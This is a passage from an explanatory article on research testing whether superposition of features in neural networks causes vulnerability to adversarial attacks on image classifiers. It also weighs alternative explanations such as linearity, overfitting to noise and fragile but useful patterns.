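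Attacks also increased the number of active entries in the same SAEs. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average rose 2.8-fold, from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for strongly attacked ones. In earlier stages it rose by 10% to 40%. This would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an SAE trained on ordinary images might use more entries to represent any unusual activation. Images with random changes that disturb the activations by the same amount would be a useful control.

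*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which uses entropy to estimate the number of "effective features", gives a more complicated picture of adversarial training. Four entries that each account for a quarter of the total activation count as four effective features. If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, they count as only about 1.2.

The hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability predicts that adversarial training should always reduce the number of effective features. In small image classifiers, the result depended on the task and the size of the network. The number as much as doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Narrow networks tended to lose effective features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers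 had up to four times as many as before.

The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, whereas a crowded one has to drop some. If so, a network can become more robust without reducing superposition. But their measure gives little weight to rare features, which superposition should affect most. An increase in it may also mean only that the network uses the same features more evenly. Some results also didn't fit their explanation. For example, in some networks mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

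The measure did behave as the theory predicts in another experiment, with small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. These tasks use most of their features on every input, so overlap between features should cause too much interference. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the number of effective features never clearly exceeded it. Instead, the networks lost features, and their performance eventually collapsed.

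Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by studying the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image in small patches, and made them pass everything through a narrow layer before choosing a class. For each successful attack, they compared the changes in class scores with the changes predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original class and the target class, since those scores have to change for an attack to succeed.

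For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. One attack that changed a truck's classification to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

Some of this agreement follows from the design. The layer has only two dimensions, so two numbers determine all ten scores, and an attack can't raise one without changing most of the others in a fixed pattern. The class directions also reflected visual similarity, with "cat" close to "dog". Such classes may overlap because they share features like fur and four legs, which would be composition rather than superposition.

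A variant without the narrow layer makes the result more relevant to ordinary networks. In this variant, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, out of 384, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Common training methods can therefore cause this kind of interference even in a wide layer, where a shortage of space can't be the reason because plenty of dimensions are unused.

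### Explanations that don't need superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, can have the same weakness. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.1 and an attacker changes each number by 0.01 in the most harmful direction, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way in 2015. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes attacks possible, but argue that the arrangement of features determines which changes work.

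Noise in the training data can also make a model too sensitive to its inputs, even when no two features share a dimension. Sun and colleagues analysed such a model, a linear regression with 128 inputs, and found that both its error and its sensitivity peaked when there were about as many training examples as inputs. At that point the model fits the noise with very large coefficients, so small changes in the input have large effects.

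Another explanation for adversarial examples is that classifiers rely on patterns that are real but fragile. Ilyas and colleagues supported this in 2019 by altering images so that an existing network would assign each one to a different class, then training new networks on the altered images labelled with those classes. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new networks still learned to classify ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition predicts this result too, because an attack that works through interference activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

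Changing the amount of superposition in a real network would help separate these explanations, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do it. Stevinson and colleagues came close by narrowing a layer, though this also limits what the network can do. The vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 89% with ten dimensions to 59% with two. When they repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, accuracy stayed higher and more stable, and the overlap between classes still increased as the layer narrowed.
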